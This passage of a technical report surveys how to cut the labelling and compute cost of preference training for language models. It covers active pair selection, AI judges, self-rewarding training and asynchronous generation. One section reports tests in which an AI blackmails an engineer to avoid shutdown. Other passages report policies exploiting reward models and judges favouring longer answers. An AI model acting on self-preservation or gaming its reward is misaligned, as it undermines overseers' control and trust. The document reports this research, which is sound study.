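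Researchers disagree about what makes a pair worth labelling. In the three-round experiment with Llama 3 8B, choosing pairs with the smallest difference in implied reward worked well. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) also favours near-ties, because they are the most ambiguous. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) instead favours pairs with a large predicted gap in quality. Different aims may explain some of this disagreement. A near-tie can help a reward model draw a finer distinction, whereas DPO may benefit more from a strong contrast between the chosen and rejected answers.

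*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence against active selection. As in the 2024 experiments, the researchers selected prompts on which the policy was uncertain, then pairs of answers with a large difference in implied reward. The policies had 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, and the tests covered harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions. Active selection brought no consistent gain over random selection. When GPT-5-mini labelled and judged harmlessness, random pairs gave the higher win rate for all three policies, and the largest gap was 85% to 66%. The researchers suggest that a modern model's own answers are already varied and relevant enough for random pairs to train it well.

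Selection also made each cycle of labelling and training take 20 times as long, 181 seconds instead of 9. Oh and colleagues consider this overhead hard to justify. With human labels, the extra time matters little, because it costs about 13 cents per cycle at the H100 price and saving a single $1 label would cover it. The argument against selection is that it produced no gain.

Active selection did help prevent collapse. When a weak reward model supplied the labels for Gemma 2B, random selection lowered scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests by 12 points on average, while active selection lowered them by less than one. Results varied widely between runs because some collapsed and others didn't. In one collapsed run, the policy gave only empty answers, yet the reward model that had labelled its training data still rated it above the starting policy more than 70% of the time. Any win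 rate, including Google DeepMind's, can hide a collapse in this way when the judge also supplied the labels.

A more elaborate selection method has produced small gains. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data* that a model may be unsure which of two answers a user prefers even when the user's earlier choices settle the question. For example, the user may have shown that they accept less clarity in exchange for a large gain in accuracy. The method uses a cheap model to score answers for correctness, completeness, clarity, conciseness and reasoning, and learns from past comparisons which trade-offs the user accepts. From eight candidate answers, it discards those that are clearly worse by these standards, then picks the two for which the remaining standards give the most conflicting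 results.

Zhang and colleagues' method raised the AlpacaEval 2 scores of three policies of about 7 billion parameters by 1.2 to 1.7 points over ordinary online DPO, using the same number of labels from another model, Kimi-K3. An earlier active selection method scored within about 0.1 points of ordinary online DPO on the same test, which supports the finding that selection by the model's own uncertainty adds little. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many labels their gains would save.

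### Spreading a few hundred labels over thousands of pairs

Galatolo and Beloucif used human labels to train a very small labeller. As a language model reads an answer, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. On average, these differ between answers that people chose and answers they rejected. They trained a linear probe, which is a simple weighted sum of the activations, on 500 labelled pairs. They then used the probe to label up to 50,000 more pairs and trained models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on those labels.

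On HH-RLHF, the probe is right only about 57% to 62% of the time, but it provides many labels. With DPO, models trained on these labels beat models trained directly on the 500 human labels in four cases out of five. With more human labels, direct training overtook the probe before reaching 2,500 labels, and for one model before reaching 1,000. In this test, the probe therefore reduced the number of human labels needed by at most a factor of five.

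The paper's larger headline claim is that 500 labels can compete with 50 to 100 times as many. Much of the evidence comes from models trained with IPO, a variant of DPO designed to overfit less. On HH-RLHF, the 14-billion-parameter model trained with IPO on probe labels beat the one trained on all 50,000 human labels in 85% of comparisons. But on two other datasets, IPO models trained on random labels beat those trained on probe labels in all ten comparisons. A method that does better with random labels than with informative ones is probably unstable, so the IPO results are weak evidence of a saving in human labels.

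Labelling with the probe added about 70% to training time, though combining the two steps could remove most of that. The approach may be most useful where a larger model would be a bad judge. On a dataset of preferences from many countries, ordinary alignment training weakened or erased the difference between activations for chosen and rejected answers. A model aligned to one group's preferences may therefore be worse at recognizing a second group's, and a few hundred labels from the second group could be more useful than any number of labels from a standard AI judge.

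### The reported savings side by side

| Study | Saving in labels | Baseline | Model | Labeller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | More than 10-fold; 1,000-fold by extrapolation | Offline RLHF | 9 billion parameters | Gemini-based reward model |
| Xu and colleagues | 14- to 17-fold | Human labels for every pair | Reward model and DPO policy | GPT-4o, with human corrections |
| Muldrew and colleagues | About a third on reviews; unclear on summaries | Random pairs | 0.8 billion | GPT-4 |
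| Oh and colleagues | None | Random pairs | 1.7 to 7 billion | Reward models and GPT-5 family |
| Galatolo and Beloucif | Up to 5-fold with DPO | Direct training on human labels | 0.6 to 14 billion | Existing human labels, extended by a probe |
| Zhang and colleagues | Not measured; 1 to 2 points better at equal labels | Online DPO | 7 billion | Kimi-K3 |

The largest savings came from methods that changed more than which pairs were labelled. Google DeepMind's method also updates the policy and the reward model continuously, and targeted feedback uses GPT-4o for most of the labelling. Changing only the choice of pairs saved little or nothing. The failure of active selection with DPO doesn't refute Google DeepMind's result, because Google DeepMind's method relies on a separate reward model, which DPO doesn't use. Asghari and colleagues tried updating the policy without one and found the results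 uncompetitive.

### When more data adds little

Using labels better can't help a policy much if it stops improving for other reasons. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) trained more than 20 models with 9 to 200 billion parameters, mainly on mathematics, code and general chat. With more than 200,000 prompts for policy training, test scores rose quickly at first and then almost stopped rising, even though the reward kept climbing. Generating four answers per prompt instead of one brought most of the benefit available from extra sampling. Larger policies gained less. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement on reasoning tests fell from 4.4 points for the smallest policy to 1.9 for the largest.

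More data for the reward model helped in this study, although Asghari and colleagues cite it as evidence that current methods gain little from more preference data. The extra data that added little were prompts for training the policy, which need no human labels. In tests on mathematics, the reward model got better at picking the best of several solutions as the number of labelled questions grew, with no sign of levelling off. For the same total number of labelled solutions, covering more questions worked better than labelling more solutions to each. These labels marked solutions right or wrong, so the result is about skill rather than preferences. If it also holds for preferences, a developer should spread labels over many different prompts.

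The results for chat quality were less encouraging. On AlignBench, a Chinese-language test, policies trained with a 9-billion-parameter reward model scored higher than those trained with a 32-billion-parameter one. Hou and colleagues suspect that the larger model fitted the noise in the preference labels.

Researchers at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, had a similar result with prompts. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) added 5 million new prompts to an original million and saw no improvement. The reward model scored the policy's answers above the reference answers on about 90% of the new prompts, but the researchers read the answers and found that many were worse and had merely exploited the reward model. Training improved when they kept only the lowest-scoring tenth of the new prompts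 and began with code and mathematics, where checks are harder to fool.

A plateau like this also distorts label savings expressed as a ratio. If offline RLHF levels off at a win rate of 70% and another method reaches 71%, offline RLHF cannot match it with any number of labels. The ratio is then infinite, even though the other method's win rate is only one percentage point higher.

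## Experiments on AI feedback and synthetic data

A developer can replace most human labels by having a model judge responses, write training examples, or both, as Nvidia did for Nemotron-4. AI labels cost cents and arrive in seconds, but they carry the judging model's mistakes into training. Much of the evidence concerns conduct, because Anthropic developed the method to train harmlessness. The experiments on summaries and general chat involve both conduct and skill.

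### Replacing the writer and the judge

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained assistants of up to 52 billion parameters to be harmless without human labels marking answers as harmful. Instead, they wrote 16 principles and a few worked examples for a model to follow.

In the first stage, a model replaces the human writer. A model trained only to be helpful receives a prompt designed to provoke a harmful answer, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and recommends an app for doing so. When instructed to critique that answer for harm, the model writes that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. When instructed to rewrite the answer without the harm, it advises against hacking. Anthropic repeated the critique and revision four times for each of 182,831 prompts, drawing a principle at random each time. People wrote 42,496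 of the prompts and a model wrote the rest. Anthropic then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

Each prompt required nine generated texts, or about 1.6 million in all. A developer with limited compute could probably manage with two per prompt, the answer and one revision made without a critique. The first revision usually removed most of the harm, and critiques made little difference for large models, although harmlessness scores kept rising with further revisions.

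Rejection sampling also replaces the human writer, but it can only choose among answers the model already gives, whereas revision can produce an answer the model would rarely write on its own.

In the second stage, a judging model replaces the human judge. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt. The judging model then reads the conversation, one principle and the two answers, marked A and B. The probabilities it gives to "A" and "B" as the next token become the label, so if these are 80% and 20%, the label is 80% for A. Such graded labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. When the judging model reasoned in writing first, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0% or 100%, and the model being trained learned to give extreme answers. Limiting the labels to between 40% and 60% worked better.

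Anthropic trained the reward model on 182,831 of these AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. At the $1 per label assumed earlier, replacing the AI comparisons with human ones would have cost about $183,000. Anthropic then trained a policy with the usual reinforcement learning, and crowdworkers found it less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than one trained on human labels for both harmlessness and helpfulness.

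That comparison favours the AI labels. Anthropic told the crowdworkers to prefer responses that explained the assistant's objections over those that evaded the question, but the human harmlessness labels dated from an earlier period, when workers had rewarded evasion. Updating them would have required another round of collection, whereas a developer using AI labels can edit the principles and relabel the data. Bai and colleagues edited their principles when overtrained policies began to scold users or assure them that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

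### AI and human labels compared

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google made the first direct comparison of human and AI labels. They trained policies from the smallest PaLM 2 model, using either existing human labels or labels from the largest PaLM 2 model. The table shows how often people rated the policies' answers harmless or preferred them to the fine-tuned starting model's.

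| Measure | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred | 73% | 71% |
| Summaries preferred, corrected for length | 61% | 59% |
| Helpful answers preferred | 64% | 63% |
| Helpful answers preferred, corrected for length | 61% | 61% |
| Answers rated harmless | 76% | 88% |

The starting model's answers were harmless 64% of the time. The advantage of AI labels on harmlessness was statistically significant, but the uncorrected differences on the other two tasks were not.

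The AI labels did as well as human labels, even though a helpfulness reward model trained on AI labels matched 67.8% of held-out human choices, against 76.0% for one trained on human labels. Accuracy on held-out choices is therefore an imperfect guide to how good the policy will be, but it still matters. When better instructions raised the AI judge's agreement with people from 76.1% to 78.0%, people preferred the resulting policy's summaries 59% of the time.

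Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost 6 cents and a human label 67 cents. The AI figure covers two passes, each reading 830 tokens and writing 61 tokens of reasoning, at GPT-4's 2023 prices. The human figure applies Google's annotation rate to 304 words. At these rates, labelling the 92,000 comparisons in the summary dataset would cost about $5,500 with AI and $62,000 with human annotators. The estimate leaves out the cost of training annotators and setting up the AI judge.

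A later comparison was less favourable to AI labels. Xu and colleagues used HH-RLHF, the source of Lee and colleagues' dialogue tasks. Their policy trained only on GPT-4o's labels did 6.5 points worse than their policy trained on human labels. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because a model evaluated Xu and colleagues' results, whereas people evaluated the earlier ones. But they do show that a capable AI labeller doesn't guarantee parity with human labels.

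### What a judge costs

Suppose the judge has 405 billion parameters and reads two 1,000-token answers with another 1,000 tokens of prompt and instructions. It writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning, then repeats both steps with the answers in the opposite order. In total, reading takes $4.9\times10^{15}$ FLOP and writing takes $3.2\times10^{15}$. If the chips write at a quarter of their reading speed, a label takes about 45 H100-seconds and costs 3.4 cents.

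At that price, the 250,000 labels in the five-round example cost $8,500. This is about a thirtieth of the $250,000 assumed for human labels, but more than the $7,700 for all the other compute.

Reasoning accounts for almost three-quarters of the judge's cost, and it may not be worth the money. In Google's summary test, reasoning raised the judge's agreement with people only from 77.4% to 78.0%. Averaging the verdicts from 16 reasoning attempts lowered agreement to between 72.8% and 76.2%. The test used PaLM 2, and newer models reason much better, so a developer would need to repeat the test with a newer model.

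Judging each pair of answers in both orders takes twice the compute but corrects for the judge's bias towards a particular position. The largest PaLM 2 model chose the same position in both orders for 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so for 56%. Agreement with people also fell from 78.0% with the largest model as judge to 62.7% with the smallest.

Costs rise fastest when the judge scores every rollout. Lee and colleagues tried this by replacing the reward model with a small judge that rated answers from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. People preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those from a policy whose reward model had learned from the same judge's labels. One likely reason is that a reward model becomes outdated as the policy changes. Scoring all 4 million rollouts in the five-round example would cost about $62,000, eight times the cost of the original compute,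 if the 405-billion-parameter judge read 2,000 tokens and wrote 2,000 for each rollout.

Setting up an AI judge has its own cost, because developers need human labels to find out which judging instructions work. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested two sets of instructions on the same model. The model's rankings of answer pairs matched people's rankings 65% of the time with one set and 27% with the other. Lee and colleagues used 3,000 to 4,000 human labels per task to choose their instructions. A developer can spread this cost over other uses because, as Lambert notes, the same judging tools also work for evaluation and for scoring answers against written rubrics.

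### Errors that more AI labels don't remove

A judge's random mistakes average out over many labels, but its consistent mistakes don't. Suppose people prefer the longer of two otherwise similar answers 40% of the time, while an AI judge prefers it 60% of the time. With $N$ AI labels, the typical error in estimating people's preference is

$$\sqrt{0.2^2+\frac{0.24}{N}}$$

where 0.2 is the judge's bias and the other term is sampling noise. The error is 20.6 percentage points with 100 labels and 20.0 with a million. Six human labels also have a typical error of 20 points, so on this question an unlimited number of AI labels is worth six human ones. A policy trained on the AI labels would learn to write longer answers, and the same judge would favour still longer ones in the next round.

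ABC-Align uses a few human labels to correct such a bias during training. People label $n$ pairs, and the judge labels the same pairs plus a much larger set. Frankel and colleagues combine three estimates of the direction in which training should change the model:

$$\hat g=a\,g_{\text{human}}+b\,g_{\text{AI, large set}}+(1-a-b)\,g_{\text{AI, same pairs}}$$

If the judge's bias is $B$, the bias left in $\hat g$ is $(1-a)B$, however many AI labels there are. Setting $a$ to 1 removes all the bias but leaves much of the noise from having few human labels. The other weight, $b$, affects only the noise. With unlimited AI labels, the best choice is

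$$a=\frac{B^2}{B^2+S/n}$$

where $S$ is, as before, the part of the human-label variance that the AI labels can't explain.

In the example about length, suppose the developer buys 60 human labels, and the judge's choices on individual pairs give no further information about people's choices, so that $S$ is 0.24. The human labels alone have a typical error of 6.3 points. The best $a$ is 0.91, and adding the AI labels reduces the error only to 6.0 points. But if the judge had preferred longer answers 42% of the time, its bias would be 2 points, the best $a$ would be 0.09, and the combined error would be 1.9 points. Reaching that error with human labels alone would take about 660 of them. This elevenfold saving is well beyond the factor-of-two limit on unbiased estimates.

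ABC-Align adjusts both weights during training. Frankel and colleagues report that it outperformed earlier ways of combining the two kinds of label when human labels were scarce. Their largest experiments trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using DPO on chat preferences and GRPO on school-level mathematics. These experiments cover both conduct and skill, but only at small scale.

### Dividing the labels between people and models

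Routing is another way to use both human and model labels. It sends some comparisons to people and the rest to a model. Constitutional AI split them by subject, so people judged helpfulness and a model judged harm. Xu and colleagues sent people the pairs that GPT-4o had probably labelled incorrectly.

Routing some pairs to human labellers saves more when the developer is better at finding the AI judge's mistakes. Suppose the judge is wrong on 20% of pairs, people are always right and a human label costs $1. If the developer sends people random pairs, a fifth of their labels correct a mistake, so each correction costs $5. If the developer can pick out pairs on which the judge is wrong half the time, each correction costs $2. Pooling human and AI labels may not improve on human labels alone. When Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both, people preferred the resulting policy's summaries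 to the starting model's 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone.

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, keep every AI label but give less weight to the doubtful ones. They train a small model on some of the human labels and use it to label the remaining pairs. If the model gives its chosen answer a probability $p$ of being better, that pair's weight in DPO is $2p-1$, so a choice at 55% gets a weight of 0.1 and a choice at 95% gets 0.9.

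In the main examples, small models with 125 million or 500 million parameters labelled data for policies with 1.3 billion and 7 billion. On HH-RLHF, using human labels for 20% of the pairs, about 34,000, gave better results than ordinary DPO with human labels for all of them. In a related test, training on only the 30% of pairs on which the small model was most confident also beat using all the human labels. At $1 per human label, the method would cut the cost of human labelling from about $170,000 to $34,000. Labelling the other pairs costs almost nothing, because a model with 125 million parameters needs 560 times less compute per token than one with 70 billion.

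This result, like Xu and colleagues' similar finding, probably arises because a method that gives less weight to close calls also gives less weight to much of the noise in HH-RLHF's labels. With more careful annotators, the saving might be smaller. Afzali and colleagues ran each experiment only once and used reward models to score the policies. A reward model may favour the same clear-cut differences that made the small model confident.

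### Models that judge their own answers

In self-rewarding training, the model being trained also judges its own answers. Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of judging. A model wrote the judging examples, and the researchers kept only those whose scores agreed with human rankings.

In each later round, the model wrote four answers to a new prompt and gave each one three scores out of 5. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a pair for DPO. The second version of the model trained on 3,964 pairs judged by the first, and the third trained on 6,942 pairs judged by the second.

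| Version | Trained on | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Examples based on human data | 9.94% | 78.7% |
| Second | Pairs judged by the first | 15.38% | 80.4% |
| Third | Pairs judged by the second | 20.44% | 81.7% |

The two self-judged rounds added 5.4 and 5.1 points to the win rate, with little sign of levelling off. But the average answer more than doubled in length, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the improvement. Gains on mathematics and reasoning were small. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that earlier self-rewarding methods did poorly on mathematics, and has the model judge individual steps instead. Yuan and colleagues did not evaluate safety, so their results don't show whether self-judging improves harmlessness.

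The model's judging improved much less than its answers. Before training on any judging examples, it agreed with human rankings 65.1% of the time. Training on 1,630 examples based on human rankings raised this by 13.6 points, and the two self-judged rounds added only another 3.0.

Each pair also required 12 judgments. If every answer has 1,000 tokens, processing the answers for these judgments takes more compute than the DPO training ($24N$ FLOP per token of answer length, compared with $16N$). A developer could cut this to $8N$ by processing each answer once and reusing the result for all three of its scores.

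*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies a simplified version of self-rewarding in which an answer's reward is the logarithm of its probability under the current model. Training then makes probable answers more probable. In the simplest case, each round squares the ratio between two answers' probabilities. A model that starts out choosing one of two answers 60% of the time will choose it 69% of the time after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. This helps if the model's first choice was usually right, but entrenches the error if it was wrong.

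Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, measured how a model's errors in judging its own answers build up over rounds of training. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on safety prompts for three rounds and treated GPT-5's verdicts as correct. The model's own judgments initially agreed with GPT-5's 84.8% of the time, and the quality of its answers rose from 89.9% to 92.2%. The researchers then repeated the training with some of the correct judgments reversed. Reversing 5% of them cut the gain from 2.3 points to 0.3, and reversing 15% led to a loss of 13.3 points.

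To find the source of the loss, Zhu and colleagues compared training in which the model kept judging itself with training in which the judge stayed frozen. Both versions shared the same first round, with 15% of correct judgments reversed. By the third round, quality had fallen a further 12.8 points with self-judging, but only 0.1 points with the frozen judge. Most of the later loss therefore came from the model becoming a worse judge as it trained on bad labels.

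Freezing the judge looks like a precaution with small drawbacks. It requires memory for a second model, and in Yuan and colleagues' experiment it would have given up at most 3 points of agreement with people. The threshold below which self-judging becomes harmful varied with the model and the task, so a developer can't rely on the figures for Llama 3.1 8B. Checking a sample of judgments against human labels after each round would help catch the decline.

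### Data that explains reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports other experiments at Anthropic on which kinds of synthetic data improve a model's conduct in situations unlike its training. The researchers further trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different synthetic datasets and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests. The tests used fictional dilemmas in which an AI can pursue its goal unethically, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

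| Added training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, filtered for good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that reason about ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same kind of data, in a larger set | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and Claude explains what to do and why. Although this data was much less like the test, training on it matched the results of the best test-like data with 1/28 as many tokens. It also gave the best overall result on a separate automated audit of misbehaviour. Training on test-like dilemmas improved test scores but did not reduce misbehaviour on the separate audits.

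The quality of the answers mattered more than their number. Claude drafted each piece of advice, then rewrote it using the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without the rewrite, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. The rewrite is a later form of the 2022 revision step, and it worked far better here than filtering, which is a form of rejection sampling. Filtering with the reward model from Anthropic's ordinary RLHF worked even worse than filtering with a language model. Kutasov and colleagues think this reward model was poorly calibrated for such situations.

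Training on a large set of longer documents about the constitution, with an emphasis on stories of AIs behaving well, also helped. In one experiment it reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

The compute saved by using fewer tokens is trivial. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's size, but for a 70-billion-parameter model, one pass over 3 million tokens costs about $2.40 by the $6N$ rule, and 85 million tokens cost $68. Writing and rewriting the data costs more, and trying many versions of a dataset multiplies the cost. If one small dataset can improve the model's conduct in situations the developer never thought to include, the more valuable saving comes from needing fewer rounds of training and feedback.

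Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, is more cautious about how often that happens. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues found both kinds of result. Their success came from a few carefully built datasets, tested mainly on older models.

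Both accounts help show when another round is worthwhile, though neither compares different numbers of rounds. If training carries over poorly to new situations, each new use of a model may need its own data and therefore another round. For example, almost all of Claude 4's harmlessness training consisted of chats without tools, and it didn't prepare the model well for dilemmas in which it could act. More rounds on familiar situations would not have fixed this. A developer also can't decide when to stop by using the score on a test the model was trained for. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas similar to those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

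## Measurements of cheaper generation and retraining

When a model or an automatic check judges the answers, most of a round's remaining cost is GPU time for generating answers and updating the policy. Most measurements of ways to cut that time come from training models' skills in mathematics, code and computer tasks. The same methods also work when the reward is for conduct, but fewer people have tested them there.

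### Where the GPU time goes

Generation accounts for only a quarter of the FLOPs in the least compute-intensive form of GRPO, according to the earlier formulas, but it usually takes most of the time on real chips. Six papers report how training time is split between generation and other stages: *RollPacker* (2025), *History Rhymes* (2025), *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025), *EfficientRollout* (2026), *BatchGen* (2026) and *TAILROLL* (2026). All six propose faster training systems, so their figures may be biased towards showing a large problem.

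| Source | Generation's share of training time | Time lost to waiting |
|---|---|---|
| *RollPacker* | About 70% | Not given as a share |
| *History Rhymes* | 91% for mathematics, 84% for code | First GPU to finish idles for 76% of generation |
| *Fast LLM Post-training* | 70–80% | About half of GPU time |
| *EfficientRollout* | 58–71% | 99% of answers done in 30 seconds, the whole batch in 88 |
| *BatchGen* | 60–80% | Last eight or fewer of 256 answers take 30–80% of generation |
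| *TAILROLL* | 50–76% | GPUs idle for 17–57% of generation |

Scoring and updating account for the rest. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that a training step took 868 seconds when one 4-billion-parameter model scored the answers, and 1,043 seconds when three models totalling 16 billion parameters did. If scoring time is proportional to model size, scoring with the single model took roughly 58 seconds, or 7% of the step.

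Generation doesn't always use most of the GPU time. In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to write short summaries, with one GPU generating and three updating. Each update took twice as long as the generation, so generation accounted for a seventh of the GPU time in use. Software also affected generation speed. vLLM, a program built for generation, produced short answers from a 7-billion-parameter model 12 times as fast as a popular training library did.

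### One long answer in a batch

Generation is slow partly because the policy produces one token at a time, and partly because answers vary greatly in length. In ordinary synchronous training, the update can't start until the last answer is complete. In *RollPacker*'s measurements, three-quarters of the answers ended by about 1,100 tokens, but the longest ran to 16,000.

Suppose eight GPUs write eight answers each, and 63 of the 64 answers finish within 30 seconds while one takes 90. The developer pays for 720 GPU-seconds, but seven GPUs are idle for the last 60 seconds, which wastes 420 GPU-seconds, or 58% of the total. Without the long answer, the batch would have taken 240 GPU-seconds, so one answer triples the cost of generation. Renting more GPUs wouldn't help, because the long answer would still take about 90 seconds and more GPUs would be idle. If the update then uses all eight GPUs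 for 30 seconds, the full step takes 120 seconds.

Throwing away the long answer to save time could teach the policy to keep its answers short, even on hard problems that need more work. Speculative decoding instead speeds up the long answer. A method that takes little compute drafts several tokens, and the policy checks them all in one pass and keeps those it accepts. *Beat the long tail* (2025) points out that this suits the end of a batch, when the chips have spare capacity, and that it doesn't change what the model writes. If it halved the last 60 seconds in the example, the step would take 90 seconds instead of 120.

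Overlapping the stages within a training step gives a smaller speedup. *Fast LLM Post-training* tested one such system, RLHFuse, on a workload with long answers and found that it sped up training by only 3%.

### Training on slightly old answers

Asynchronous training avoids the wait by updating the policy on some GPUs while others keep generating, but the update then uses answers from a slightly older version of the policy.

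In the example, each step uses 300 GPU-seconds for generation and 240 for updating. If none of the eight GPUs were ever idle, a step would take about 68 seconds instead of 120.

Noukhovitch and colleagues tested asynchronous training, which ran one step behind generation. On a chat task with Llama 3.1 8B, it took 38% less time than synchronous training. With both methods, GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to human-written ones 57.2% of the time. On school-level mathematics with a 1-billion-parameter model, asynchronous training cut the time from 218 minutes to 129, and accuracy was 52.6%, against 52.2% for synchronous training. The paper calls the mathematics run "68% faster", which is the increase in speed. The time saved was 41%, close to the 38% saved on the chat task.

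Both runs had generation and updating on separate GPUs, and overlapping two such stages can at most halve the time. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* reports larger speed-ups, of four times or more, on mathematics, preference tuning and automated red-teaming, with models of up to 7 billion parameters. Its method also uses a different training objective and favours recent, high-scoring answers, so asynchrony probably accounts for only part of the gain.

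Lambert mentions that a developer may also find it easier to spread a run over several data centres if the generating chips need new parameters less often.

**How old the answers can be.** Training can correct for an old answer by weighting it by $w$, its probability under the current policy divided by its probability when it was written. Small changes multiply over a long answer. If each token has become 0.5% more probable, an answer of 1,000 tokens has become about 147 times as probable. A few answers then dominate the update, and the batch is worth far fewer answers than it contains. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

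$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If one of 64 answers has a weight of 64 and the others have a weight of 1, the batch is only as informative as about four equally weighted answers. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a sharp drop in this effective number of answers reliably predicts the noise that destabilizes training.

Noukhovitch and colleagues measured how much quality is lost when a policy trains on summaries it wrote several updates earlier. Every run made 256 updates on about 130,000 summaries, but the interval between new batches of summaries ranged from one update to 64. An interval of two updates made little difference, and quality fell steadily at longer intervals. PPO gave the best results with fresh summaries but deteriorated sharply with old ones. Online DPO, which labels pairs of the policy's own recent summaries and trains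 on them, held up best and was the only method to learn much at an interval of 64 updates. Larger policies lost less quality.

At that extreme, the policy generated answers in only four large batches, so the test is also evidence about the number of rounds. With the same number of answers, many small batches worked better than a few large ones. The reward model stayed fixed throughout, so the result applies to fresh answers but not to fresh human labels.

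There is no agreed limit on how old the answers used in training can be. Scale AI's researchers, in experiments described below, allowed answers up to four versions old. Huang and colleagues lower the learning rate whenever the effective sample size drops, and report stable training on mathematics and reasoning with answers 128 steps old. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a method designed for old answers matched or beat GRPO on competition mathematics and code while using fewer samples. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) describes a way to overlap generation and training without using old answers. For preference training, the evidence is strongest for using answers one step old.

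### Training without a critic

*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that dropping PPO's critic, as GRPO does, saves close to half of the run's memory. But a developer can use a critic to see which parts of an answer helped, whereas GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit. Training without a critic may therefore require more answers per update.

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, studied this trade-off at Scale AI in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They describe an update by how closely its direction matches the ideal one, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For a batch of $B$ answers, the expected match is about

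$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

where $\nu$ measures the noise in a single answer's contribution and $c$ is the best match that any batch size can reach. A critic reduces the noise, but its prediction errors also lower $c$, and a larger batch can't repair that.

For illustration, if GRPO has $c=1$ and $\nu=4{,}000$ and PPO has $c=0.8$ and $\nu=500$, then with 128 answers per update, PPO's match is 0.36 and GRPO's is 0.18. With 16,384 answers, PPO's match is 0.79 and GRPO's is 0.90. The two are equal at about 5,700 answers. In simulated control tasks, where the researchers could measure the noise directly, it rose with the length of the task, so on longer tasks GRPO overtakes PPO at larger batches.

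The language-model runs followed the same pattern. The table shows average test scores, with the best of the PPO settings in each row.

| Task | Answers per update | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 3-billion-parameter model | 4 | 43.0 | 40.3 |
| | 16 | 45.2 | 43.3 |
| | 256 | 47.3 | 46.5 |
| | 1,024 | 48.1 | 48.3 |
| | 4,096 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Computer tasks, 4-billion-parameter model | 128 | 33.8 | 29.1 |
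| | 512 | 38.8 | 32.9 |
| | 2,048 | 39.1 | 38.9 |

On the computer tasks, where the model types commands into a terminal for up to 64 turns, PPO with 128 answers per update did about as well as GRPO with 512, and took an estimated 91 H100-hours compared with GRPO's 342. The PPO figure excludes about 50 hours of earlier critic training that all the PPO runs shared. Including that training, a single run would take about 141 hours, still well under half of GRPO's total. With 2,048 answers per update, GRPO matched PPO using 18 to 29% less compute.

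The comparison also depended on how much weight PPO gave to the critic's predictions. In mathematics, once updates used 1,024 answers, GRPO clearly overtook the PPO version that relied most on those predictions, but only matched the other PPO versions.

The result for computer tasks comes from one training run per setting. It agrees with earlier work by de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues (2025), who found that methods without a critic did worse than PPO in classic control problems, except on short tasks. Wei and colleagues didn't test preference training. Chat answers are closer in length to the mathematics solutions than to the computer tasks. On mathematics, PPO's lead was already below one point at 256 answers per update, so a critic probably adds little for chat unless batches are small.

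### Low-rank adapters

Updating a large model requires much more memory than running it. A common setup uses 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the parameter, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for the optimizer's running averages and more precise copy of the parameter. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs 1,120 gigabytes for training, compared with 140 gigabytes for generation alone.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original parameters frozen and trains a small addition to them. A weight matrix $W$ becomes

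$$W'=W+\gamma BA$$

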